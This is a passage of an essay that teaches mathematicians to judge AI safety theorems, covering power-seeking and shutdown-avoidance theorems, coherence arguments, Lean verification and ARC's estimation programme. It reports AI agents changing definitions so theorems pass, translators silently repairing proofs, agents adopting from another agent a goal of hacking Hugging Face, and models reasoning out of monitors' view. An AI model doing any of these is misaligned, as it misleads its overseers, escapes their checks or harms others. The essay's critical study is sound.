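### Corollaries that need another premise

Three months later, Yao (2025) makes a broader claim in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*. According to the main theorem, catastrophic failures are inevitable in any universal approximator that is useful on real-world tasks. A universal approximator is a family of functions that can come as close as we like to any continuous function on a bounded region. Neural networks and polynomials are both examples.

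The proof starts from the fact that the family can approximate wildly unstable functions, and concludes that every useful member is unstable. That doesn't follow, because a family can contain both stable and unstable functions. The polynomials, for example, include constants as well as functions that oscillate violently. To close the gap, Yao argues that real tasks require instability, and cites adversarial examples, which are inputs altered imperceptibly so that a network gets them wrong. But these examples are evidence against this, because the network's answer counts as wrong only because the right answer didn't change, so the function it should have learned is stable at that point.

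A quantitative version gives K·exp(−αC/δᵈ) as an upper bound on the volume of inputs where a network is stable. Here C is the number of neurons or parameters, δ is the size of the disturbance, d is the dimension of the input, and K and α are constants. A large network whose weights are all zero has constant output, so it is stable at every input, but C is large and the bound is close to zero. In a worked example, the largest safe value of C is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, which rules out even a network with one neuron.

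The paper then draws seven corollaries, and most would not follow even if the theorem were true:

- An AI cannot give mathematical guarantees about another AI's safety, because it would itself be prone to failure. But an unreliable system can find a proof that a small, simple program then checks.
- A system that modifies itself to become safer at least doubles its density of failures. Density is a fraction of the input space, and the paper puts it at essentially 1 for GPT-4, so doubling it would give 2.
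- Any system that could fully interpret a universal approximator must itself be uninterpretable. The theorem is about instability, and nothing in it connects instability with being hard to interpret.
- No computation can get around these results, because none can violate a theorem. That is true of any theorem, and no help in deciding whether this one has been proved.

Yao acknowledges the obvious objection that neural networks work, but replies that their failures are latent. Ordinary data occupy a thin part of the input space, so everyday inputs seldom trigger a failure, while adversarial or unfamiliar inputs easily can. This is a reasonable informal account. But Yao adds that training favours locally stable regions, and in that case we can infer little about trained networks from a result about randomly chosen ones. Neither paper proves that perfect control of a neural network is impossible,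 though it may well be.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers can also misreport a correct theorem. For years, safety researchers including Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it maximises expected utility, because otherwise it will follow strategies that are worse, by its own preferences, than others available to it. They attributed this claim to "coherence theorems". In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems they cited has this conclusion.

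The best known is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which Levine also calls a coherence theorem. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four hypotheses:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences contain no cycles.
- Continuity: small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse a preference.
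- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent prefers.

If all four hypotheses hold, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The theorem does not imply that an agent violating one of the hypotheses does badly, so that conclusion needs a separate argument.

The familiar argument for transitivity, which Levine gives right after the theorem, is that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay to trade its way around the cycle and end up poorer. Completeness is harder to justify. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, and also none between B and A⁻, a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B and then B for A⁻, ending up with something it likes less than A. Thornley pointed out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse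 than one it has already turned down. It then refuses A⁻, though its preferences are still incomplete.

Yudkowsky replied that Thornley had not distinguished coherence theorems from representation theorems, which show when preferences can be represented by a utility function. That answers Thornley only if someone can state a coherence theorem with the disputed conclusion. John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more substantive reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treated an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can veto changes, and argued that the members would benefit from making agreements in advance.

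For example, suppose the committee's two members have utilities u₁ and u₂, and one of two trades will come up, with equal probability. The first trade adds 3 to u₁ and takes 1 from u₂, and the second does the reverse. If each member has a veto, the committee refuses both trades. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes up, each gains 1 on average.

More generally, if the agent can randomise, the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, any pair that can't be improved for both members maximises some weighted average of u₁ and u₂. So in a single problem with known probabilities, an agent of this kind that avoids dominated plans acts like an expected utility maximiser. But the weights can differ from one problem to the next, and its preferences need not become complete. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete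 Preferences* (2023) gives a formal rule by which such agents avoid dominated strategies.

Thornley was right about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, as a mathematician can confirm by reading its statement. The replies are instead about whether additional assumptions lead to a similar conclusion. A mathematician can also write down and check those assumptions, but whether training produces agents that satisfy them is a question about AI. Thornley has a practical interest in the answer because he has proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being shut down.

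### What Lean certifies

*The Alignment Trap* includes a note that formal verification of its core theorems in the proof assistant Lean was in progress. Lean could not have accepted Theorem 5.1 as stated, because it is false. But it would easily accept the theorem about training paths, because the third axiom already assumes almost all of the conclusion, that almost every path avoids the safe set. This verification would be genuine, but it would show only that the conclusion follows from essentially the same assumption.

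Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor point out in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what you think it means. This matters more now that AI systems write formal mathematics in bulk. *AutoformBot* (2026) describes thousands of AI agents that turned 26 textbooks into over 45,000 Lean declarations. In AI safety, Levine recommends the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which Mario Brčić maintains. It contains Lean proofs of results relevant to safety and verdicts on solutions submitted to the problems in Levine's repository.

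A wrong statement can look right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, so anyone trying to prove it would discover the mistake. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) includes a supposed version of the extreme value theorem that is trivially true because its two points can be the same.

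Sometimes the Lean code is correct but proves less than the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4, so the code does not certify the conjecture.

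AI translators also tend to repair the proofs they translate. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that converts students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose, and the system fixed it because the Lean version wouldn't compile otherwise. So the translation is least reliable on incorrect steps, where the reader most needs it. In the Manifund proposal *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, the applicant reports that Anthropic's Claude Code occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove.

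The written proof can differ from the formal one even when the theorem is the same. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof of blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the proof in the paper. The Lean proof still establishes the formal theorem, but it doesn't verify the written argument.

The reader therefore checks the statement instead of the proof. *AIProver* (2026) contains a checklist written for an AI system that suits a person just as well. The reader first goes through the English theorem clause by clause, finding the part of the Lean statement that expresses each object, hypothesis, quantifier and conclusion. The reader then goes through the Lean statement for anything that isn't in the English version, such as an added hypothesis or a fixed value where the English allows any value.

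The definitions behind the statement need the same treatment, and there can be many. In a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code. Xena estimates that around 5,600 of these lines contain the relevant definitions, and reports meeting nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that shortens such reviews by separating what a statement depends on from what only its proof uses.

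Authors may come to divide the work with AI agents as in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (November 2026). The agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The author chose the questions, edited the main text and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. Most of the results that the paper cites from elsewhere are not formalised, and a formal proof that needs one of them includes it as a hypothesis, so a reader also has to look for such hypotheses.

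Many theoretical safety papers are about small, self-contained models, which makes their proofs easier to check by computer. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) recommends Lean proofs for results of this kind in machine learning theory. But Lean's standard library has no vetted definition of a safe policy or a trustworthy successor, so authors have to write their own, and any dispute over the result may be entirely about that definition.

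Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, which gives conditions under which two FairBots with limited search time will cooperate, is a milder case. Levine notes that the version others have proved in Lean uses a proof calculus made for the purpose. He lists, as part of one of his open problems, whether a specific standard proof system meets the theorem's corrected hypothesis. A reader who knew only that Lean had checked the theorem could easily assume that this was settled.

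## How can the reader test whether the model fits real AI systems?

A reader who knows exactly what a theorem assumes can test how well it fits real AI systems by making a three-column table. The first column lists the assumptions. The second says what each one would mean for a trained neural network. The third says whether the assumption is false for such a network and how much of the conclusion still holds under a weaker assumption.

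Most of the assumptions will be false, as they usually are in physics, so the last column matters most. Two AI safety researchers debated this using a bridge as an example. The first pointed out that engineers who didn't know about resonance could have proved a bridge safe using assumptions that left it out, and the bridge could still have fallen. The second replied that a proof covering all outside forces of realistic strength and frequency would have ruled out a collapse from resonance, even if nobody had thought of it. Where an assumption is only roughly true, the second researcher wanted to calculate how much the error changes the result, then use outside knowledge to check that the real error is small enough. The newer work on tiling agents includes such a calculation. Many safety theorems have no error term, so the reader has to find out whether anyone has proved a weaker version.

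It also helps to ask where the result would enter practice. Levine divides the making of an AI system into five stages and illustrates them with an imaginary tool that proves inequalities:

- Define: given some hypotheses and an inequality, the tool must produce a formal proof or answer "unknown".
- Measure: its score is the fraction of benchmark statements it proves within a limit on time and proof length.
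- Train: it learns from examples of proofs, such as arguments from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means.
- Test: its developers try it on inequalities they held back from training.
- Deploy: mathematicians use it to prove lemmas they need.

Failures in use then reveal gaps in the earlier stages. If the tool proves a weaker statement than the mathematician intended, the definition was wrong. If it scores well because the benchmark is full of short template problems but can't prove a lemma somebody needs, the measure was wrong. Zero denominators may have been rare in the training examples, and the test may have missed the problem because its inequalities reused the same substitutions.

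A theorem is usually about one or two of these stages and takes the others for granted. For example, a theorem about agents that behave optimally assumes that training has succeeded completely, so we can't use it alone to predict what training will produce.

### Do optimal agents avoid being switched off?

Many safety researchers worry that a capable AI with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it could do more towards the goal while running. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) turns this worry into theorems. Its model is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between them (possibly at random), and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is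 multiplied by γᵗ, for a discount rate γ below 1. As γ approaches 1, only the long-run average reward matters.

Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states and then stays there forever. In one state it is switched off, and in each of the other three it is running in a different room. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward goes to the state with the highest reward. The rewards 10, 6, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of them, and the optimal agent avoids it in the other 18.

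The general proof uses the same idea. If being switched off is strictly best under some reward function, swapping the off state's reward with the first room's makes the first room best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour being switched off. Swapping with the second or third room instead gives two more sets of arrangements, and none of the three sets overlap, so the ratio is at least three to one. Turner and colleagues prove a version for environments with random transitions and more complicated long-run behaviour. For any single state in which an agent could stay forever, at least as many arrangements of a given set of rewards favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up there.

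They also define power, as a normalised average of how well an agent could do across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest expected total reward available from state s, R(s) is the reward at s, and the average is over randomly drawn rewards. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off has power 1/2, the mean of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. An action that leads to a state with more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

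The three columns might look like this:

| Assumption | For a trained network | Does the conclusion survive without it? |
|---|---|---|
| There are finitely many states, and the agent sees which one it is in | A coding agent sees some files and messages, not the state of the world | In some cases |
| The policy is optimal | Training has found the best possible behavior in every situation | Yes, under a different condition |
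| The policy pursues the reward | The network's goal is the number its developers used to train it | Unknown |
| All arrangements of the rewards count equally | Training is as likely to produce any rearranged goal as the intended one | Not as a forecast |
| Being switched off is a single state | An AI would treat shutdown as one option among very many | No |

Turner and colleagues were open about the first two rows, cautioning that many real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. But they also wrote that agents maximising average reward would "generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". This holds for most arrangements of the rewards in their model, but a careless reader could easily take it as a prediction about AI.

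### Removing optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. Suppose a procedure takes a list of parameters, such as the rewards, and produces a decision. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of the parameters turns every choice of A into a choice of B. If n rearrangements do this without overlapping, at least n times as many parameter settings lead to B as to A. The proof is the swapping argument again, and it applies to many procedures that are far from optimal, including choosing at random, but not to a procedure that picks the same option whatever its parameters are.

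Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the retargetability condition with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player explores rooms and collects items. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, was too poor at exploring to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could have led it to prefer the other rooms. A better algorithm could reach a sword a few rooms away. If it stays in the first room because the key there has a higher reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. They speculate that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable, and that this could eventually lead to agents that seek power over people.

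This is real progress on the second row and makes the theory easier to test. Somebody can train a system twice, swapping two rewards the second time, and see whether its behavior changes accordingly. But Turner and Tadepalli still count parameter settings, and they present the step from rewards to a trained agent's goals as speculation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions a later result that assumes the agent has learned some goal consistent with its training, and points out that the theory still contains an idealisation, but in a different place.

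Turner came to think that the third row was the most serious problem. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what a network does, and the training algorithm uses the score to strengthen or weaken the behavior that produced it. This does not necessarily produce a network that aims for a high score. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner wrote that because he had accepted that this kind of training creates reward maximisers, he "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". In a footnote, he calls both papers irrelevant counting arguments. He has also said that the first paper makes the mistake strongly and the second less so, that he later added disclaimers to the first, and that he was reluctant to share the second because it might make the confusion worse. He still likes the mathematics but objects to the second column of the table, which a referee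 who checked only the proofs would have had no reason to question.

### What are the theorems counting?

Turner's 2024 essay uses an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope to show how badly counting can go wrong. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using only some of the possible sums. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the training data would get about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right, because each problem has about 20,000 possible answers. Almost every function that fits the data therefore fails on nearly all new problems, but the trained network generalised well. Training doesn't sample uniformly from these functions, and there is no reason to expect it to sample uniformly from arrangements of rewards.

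The count also depends on how the modeller defines the states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. An agent in Dreamland counts sheep and can never leave. Suppose we add 97 such states to the three rooms in our example. Of all the ways to distribute 100 different rewards, 97% make some state in Dreamland the best. The argument that most agents resist being switched off would now imply that most agents go to Dreamland and stay there. One could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument, because we could no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states.

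A commenter on LessWrong had made a similar objection with a different construction. We can add to every state a log of all the actions taken so far. The environment works as before, but its graph becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of branches. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state then has equal power. Few real goals probably depend on a log of pointless actions, but answering the objection this way requires an assumption about which goals are likely, and the theorem was meant to hold without that assumption.

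In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) complains that the theorems ignore the people who design AI systems. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so a fact about most arrangements of rewards shows only that designers need to use some judgement. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. They may be right, but this is a claim about engineering that the theorem doesn't support.

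Thorstad also distinguishes wanting some power from wanting enough to cause a catastrophe. Money is useful for almost any goal, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic and finds an important truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But it argues that such results are more likely to predict what AI agents will do if they have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

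Papers still cite the theorems to support claims about real systems. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites the 2021 result in a section headed "Why Capable Systems Develop Self-Preservation Goals". *The Veto Variable* is more careful and says it is an open empirical question whether the leading trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

Observation might show whether the model fits real AI systems, but the theorems can't. Levine writes that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of breaking into the website Hugging Face, which they got from another AI agent rather than a human. This is much better evidence than the theorems about what trained agents can do, and a reader worried about power-seeking should give it more weight than either paper. It doesn't confirm the theorems, though, because the agents didn't work out the goal from the general usefulness of power.

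The second column also goes out of date. In 2024, a commenter asked Turner about training powerful systems for a very long time on the outcomes of their actions. He agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce agency. Developers have since moved a long way toward this kind of training. His criticism of the theorems still stands, but it is less reassuring than it was when developers trained most systems mainly by imitation.

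### An agent that assumes the worst

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a design for a pessimistic agent, rather than a prediction. The agent keeps a countable list of models of the world, each with a weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It takes the models in decreasing order of weight until their total weight exceeds β, a number just below 1, and looks for the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. If β is close enough to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent won't cause a given kind of event that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

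The safety argument compares the true model of the world, μ, with a model μ_E that agrees with μ until a disaster E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Suppose both are on the agent's list and E has never happened. The two models then fit the agent's experience equally well, so the ratio of μ_E's weight to μ's stays at its initial value c. Let w be μ's initial weight. Because the world follows μ, the reciprocal of μ's weight is a nonnegative supermartingale, so the probability that the weight ever falls to δw is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, μ_E always keeps a weight of at least cδw. If 1 − β is smaller than cδw, μ_E is then always among the models the agent considers. A plan that is certain to cause E earns nothing afterwards in μ_E, so the agent looks for another plan or turns to the mentor.

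For example, if w is one in a million, c is one in a thousand and δ is 1%, then 1 − β must be below 10⁻¹¹. For a model detailed enough to describe the real world, w would be far smaller.

Nobody trains a neural network this way. A network has no explicit list of world models, and its developers cannot compute exact weights for all of them or find the plan with the best worst-case outcome. The proof depends most on the assumption that the agent never drops μ_E from its list of models. μ and μ_E make the same predictions about everything that has happened so far, so training a network to predict its data does nothing to preserve the difference between them. An approximation that drops unlikely models to save memory could drop μ_E, the model that keeps the agent safe. A mathematician can discover this problem from the proof, but would have to ask somebody who trains networks whether it can be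 avoided in practice.

Cohen later complained on a forum that safety researchers had ignored the result; the post about it had 22 upvotes and one comment. He summarised it as a proof that a certain agent, with one parameter set high enough, won't aim to kill everyone and will still reach at least human-level intelligence. A critic who had put another of Cohen's papers on a syllabus replied that this summary left out the conditions. The critic argued that the theorem applied only if we could build such an agent, restrict its initial beliefs to a set containing the right ones, and supply a human with access to the truth about the universe. The critic called it a standard academic failure to make a problem tractable with assumptions that severely reduce the result's relevance.

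Cohen answered that the theorem assumes nothing about the mentor, who could be a two-year-old or a corpse. A useless mentor would only make the performance guarantee less impressive. He also objected to the word "restrict", because the set of models can be as large as we like as long as it contains the truth. He conceded that parts of the design make it intractable, but said that computer scientists regularly make algorithms more tractable. His main complaint was that nobody had tried to find out whether the obstacles could be overcome.

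The critic edited the comment to note the disagreement but still argued that the system is only as safe as its mentor. Cohen replied that the agent wouldn't try to kill everyone even if the mentor would. He added that the mentor never needs to know what is safe, but that the guarantee about unprecedented events is interesting only if the mentor acts safely.

An outside mathematician could settle the dispute about the mentor by reading the theorem's hypotheses. They could also see the drawback of a larger set of models, which is that the true model tends to start with a smaller weight and β has to be closer to 1. The critic was right that the phrase "a certain agent" in Cohen's one-sentence summary left out a great deal. Neither Cohen nor the critic produced much evidence on whether anyone can build a useful approximation to that agent, which is a question about AI.

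### Why study a model that doesn't fit?

Perhaps the best defense of simplified models is Nate Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), a reply to experts who had reviewed MIRI's papers. Soares, who led MIRI at the time, accepted that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI usually chose problems by thinking about how to build a safe AI, rather than by working backwards from an imagined disaster. Its researchers imagined having a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for steps that nobody would know how to carry out even then. If unlimited computing power doesn't help with a step, we are missing part of the theory.

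One of Soares's examples is Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that needs infinite computing power. It considers every possible program for generating the data and favours the short ones. Suppose we use it to reason about arithmetic by letting successive bits record which sentences are true. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many induction axioms, and Soares says that the method treats them as independent. If each had probability 0.99, the first n would all be true with probability 0.99ⁿ, which tends to zero. The axioms would then all hold with probability zero, so the predictor couldn't condition on them, even with infinite computing power.

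Soares thought the trouble logical agents have with self-reference was a symptom of a deeper gap in our understanding of reasoning. The trouble is easy enough to patch in any one case, but he thought scientists often make progress by investigating problems like this. One reviewer objected that real agents will rely on heuristics. Soares replied that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. Self-referential paradoxes aren't limited to logic, so he wanted to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable before anyone builds a system that depends on them.

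He could also point to a line of research that had made progress. Two of the papers under review gave methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, one by respecting logical relationships between claims and the other by learning from statistical patterns. He agreed that neither paper was very compelling alone, but attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction, which treats sentences as stocks and sets their prices over time. Levine describes its defining condition as the requirement that no trader that runs in polynomial time and has bounded risk can make an unbounded profit. This lets a reasoner with limited resources assign sensible probabilities to claims it hasn't yet proved or refuted.

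A model can help us understand what good reasoning requires even if it doesn't resemble any existing system. This defense suits Cohen and Hutter's paper, because avoiding disasters that nobody has described in advance would be hard even on Soares's enormous computer. It doesn't work for the power-seeking theorems when people use them to forecast how trained networks will behave, because those forecasts need evidence about trained networks.

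One objection to the defense is that the gap might belong to the formalism rather than to reasoning in general. One reviewer thought that agents using the kind of evidence humans have about their own reliability probably wouldn't run into trouble with self-reference. Soares mostly agreed, noting that people more or less manage to trust themselves. He wanted to turn that intuition into mathematics, but if people can reason well enough without the missing theory, it is less urgent. Another objection is that approximations can succeed where the ideal is impossible, as they do when computer scientists verify particular programs.

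The most practical test is a research programme's record. Soares expected judgements to become easier as MIRI solved its problems or failed to. In an email that Soares included, Yudkowsky described success as a progression from a vague worry to a precise open problem, then to a solution that needs unlimited computing power, and much later to a version that works with whatever machine learning people are using. He expected the useful part to be a simple core idea, because complicated details wouldn't carry over to real AI. If a programme keeps producing solutions that need unlimited computing power and none leads to a practical method, that is evidence against the programme, though it is hard to say how many years to wait.

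Soares also bet that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first more easily than the reviewers thought. This bet is easier to judge, and it has gone badly so far. Ten years later, the leading systems are neural networks that developers train without much help from MIRI's theory. The gaps he described may still be real, but a result that fills one of them now needs more work before it makes anybody's system safer.

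### What the reader has to learn about AI

A mathematician doesn't need to be able to build an AI system to fill in the second column, but does need to know a few facts about how developers build them:

- Developers usually train a language model to predict text first, and then use rewards or human feedback to strengthen some kinds of behavior and weaken others. Nobody writes a goal into the network, and it need not adopt the reward as its goal.
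- Training can reinforce only behavior that the network actually tries. This is why DQN learned nothing about the rooms it never reached.
- Networks generalise far better than we would expect from counting the functions that fit their data, and researchers don't yet fully understand why.
- As developers add data, parameters and computing power, the error falls along a predictable curve. These scaling laws hold over many orders of magnitude and for several kinds of network, so a model that fits badly because today's systems are too weak may fit better in a few years.
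- Developers can't read a network's goals from its parameters. Levine says that they rely heavily on the text a model writes while reasoning, and that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down.

Facts like these can change how a mathematician sees a theory. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer, told an interviewer that he couldn't make sense of Watanabe's book on singular learning theory when he first picked it up, at a time when he knew little about statistics or machine learning. Years later he read a paper on scaling laws by researchers at the Chinese company Baidu, went back to the book and found he was ready for it. He now ranks it with Grothendieck's *Éléments de géométrie algébrique* as one of the two books that have influenced him most as a mathematician.

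Murfet already had the geometry but lacked a phenomenon for it to explain. The scaling laws impressed him because they held for such different networks that they seemed to reflect something universal, just as physicists find the same behavior near the critical points of very different materials. By then he had followed deep learning for years and had written a paper on reinforcement learning with colleagues, so he knew more than a short list of facts. His conversion is not evidence that Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning fits networks that developers train by gradient descent.

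## What does such an evaluation look like on a current research programme?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that tries to predict what a neural network will do by reasoning from its parameters, or weights. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the FairBot paper, runs it. ARC's research problems draw on probability, number theory and complexity theory, and a mathematician can start on some of them without having trained a network. People who know the work well, including some who have done it, disagree about whether it will make AI safer.

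Developers usually find out how a network behaves by running it on many inputs, which works badly when the dangerous behavior is rare. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million test runs have a 99.9% chance of missing it, but a popular system may handle a billion inputs in a day. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) adds that a highly intelligent system may not fall for the traps its testers set.

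### Estimating without sampling

A heuristic estimator is an algorithm G that takes a mathematical quantity X and some arguments π about it, and returns a best guess G(X | π). The arguments don't have to amount to a proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) traces the approach to a presumption of independence, treating two expressions as independent unless there is an argument that they aren't.

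Number theorists already reason this way. Suppose we want to estimate how many n below a million have both n and n + 2 prime. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, so if the two events were independent, the count would be about ∫ dx/(ln x)², or 6,250. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is, so both are odd half the time rather than a quarter of the time, which doubles the estimate to 12,500. The probability that neither is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, where independence would give 4/9, so we multiply by 3/4 and get about 9,400. Doing the same for every other prime brings the estimate to about 8,250. The true count is 8,169, and getting this close required no proof about twin primes.

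ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a similar example for AI. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds with probability one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe a catastrophe, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. But the conditions may share a cause. If one input in a billion makes the system do something that satisfies all three, the real probability is about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. The estimator then needs an argument describing the shared cause.

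ARC wants its estimators to be "mechanistic", meaning they deduce an answer from the network's structure and never assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose the structural arguments so far suggest that a network's average output over 2ⁿ inputs is 0, and the estimator then checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because no structural argument shows that those hundred inputs are typical. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of this, and the estimator has to be given it.

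ARC's central belief is the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator, and every setting of the weights has a short explanation that makes the estimator at least as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. In ARC's first attempt at a formal statement, the explanation could just contain the answer, a flaw that any mathematician might have spotted. To prevent this, the current version averages the error over randomly chosen questions about the network. "Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle as a whole.

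### Do surprising facts always have explanations?

The programme would fail if some networks behaved in surprising ways for no reason that anyone could write down. Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason, and ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states a version of this as a formal conjecture.

It concerns reversible circuits, which are built from logic gates that each compute a bijection. Let C be a reversible circuit that maps strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture says that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads a circuit and an advice string π, such that:

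- for every C for which P(C) is true, there exists a π of length polynomial in the size of C with V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

P(C) would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random permutation. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them did would be about (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ), or e^(−2ⁿ), which is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that a short piece of advice can convey.

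Unlike a proof checker, V may accept some circuits that lack the property. If it had to reject all of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. ARC also doesn't claim that every coincidence has a reason. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, explained that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance, we should expect about ten to happen with no special explanation.

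A mathematician can do useful work on such a statement without knowing any AI. ARC discarded an earlier version, about circuits that always output 1, partly because V could satisfy it without advice by trying a few random inputs. Glauber De Bona, a computer scientist, noticed that the random circuits in the second clause include some for which P is true, and asked whether the clause should exclude them. Hilton accepted either reading because such circuits should be very rare. De Bona later proved, in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, that with a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

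It is much harder to say whether the conjecture is true. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, stated a version for random neural networks, which are closer to what ARC cares about, and said they were agnostic about it. Even a proof would show only that good advice exists, not how to find it. ARC therefore has another version of the matching sampling principle, in which an algorithm finds the explanation about as quickly as training finds the weights. The conjecture is still important to the programme, because ARC has said that a refutation might lead it to change direction.

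### What ARC proved about random networks

ARC's main result so far is about untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study a simple kind of network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It has n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons each, and n outputs. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a function such as ReLU to every coordinate, while the output layer only multiplies. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The problem is to estimate a given network's average output when the input x is a standard Gaussian vector.

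With one hidden layer, we can compute the average output exactly by hand. Let w be the row of weights into a hidden neuron. Then w·x is Gaussian with standard deviation |w|, and the mean of max(0, w·x) is |w|/√(2π). Multiplying the vector of these means by the second weight matrix gives the average output without running the network.

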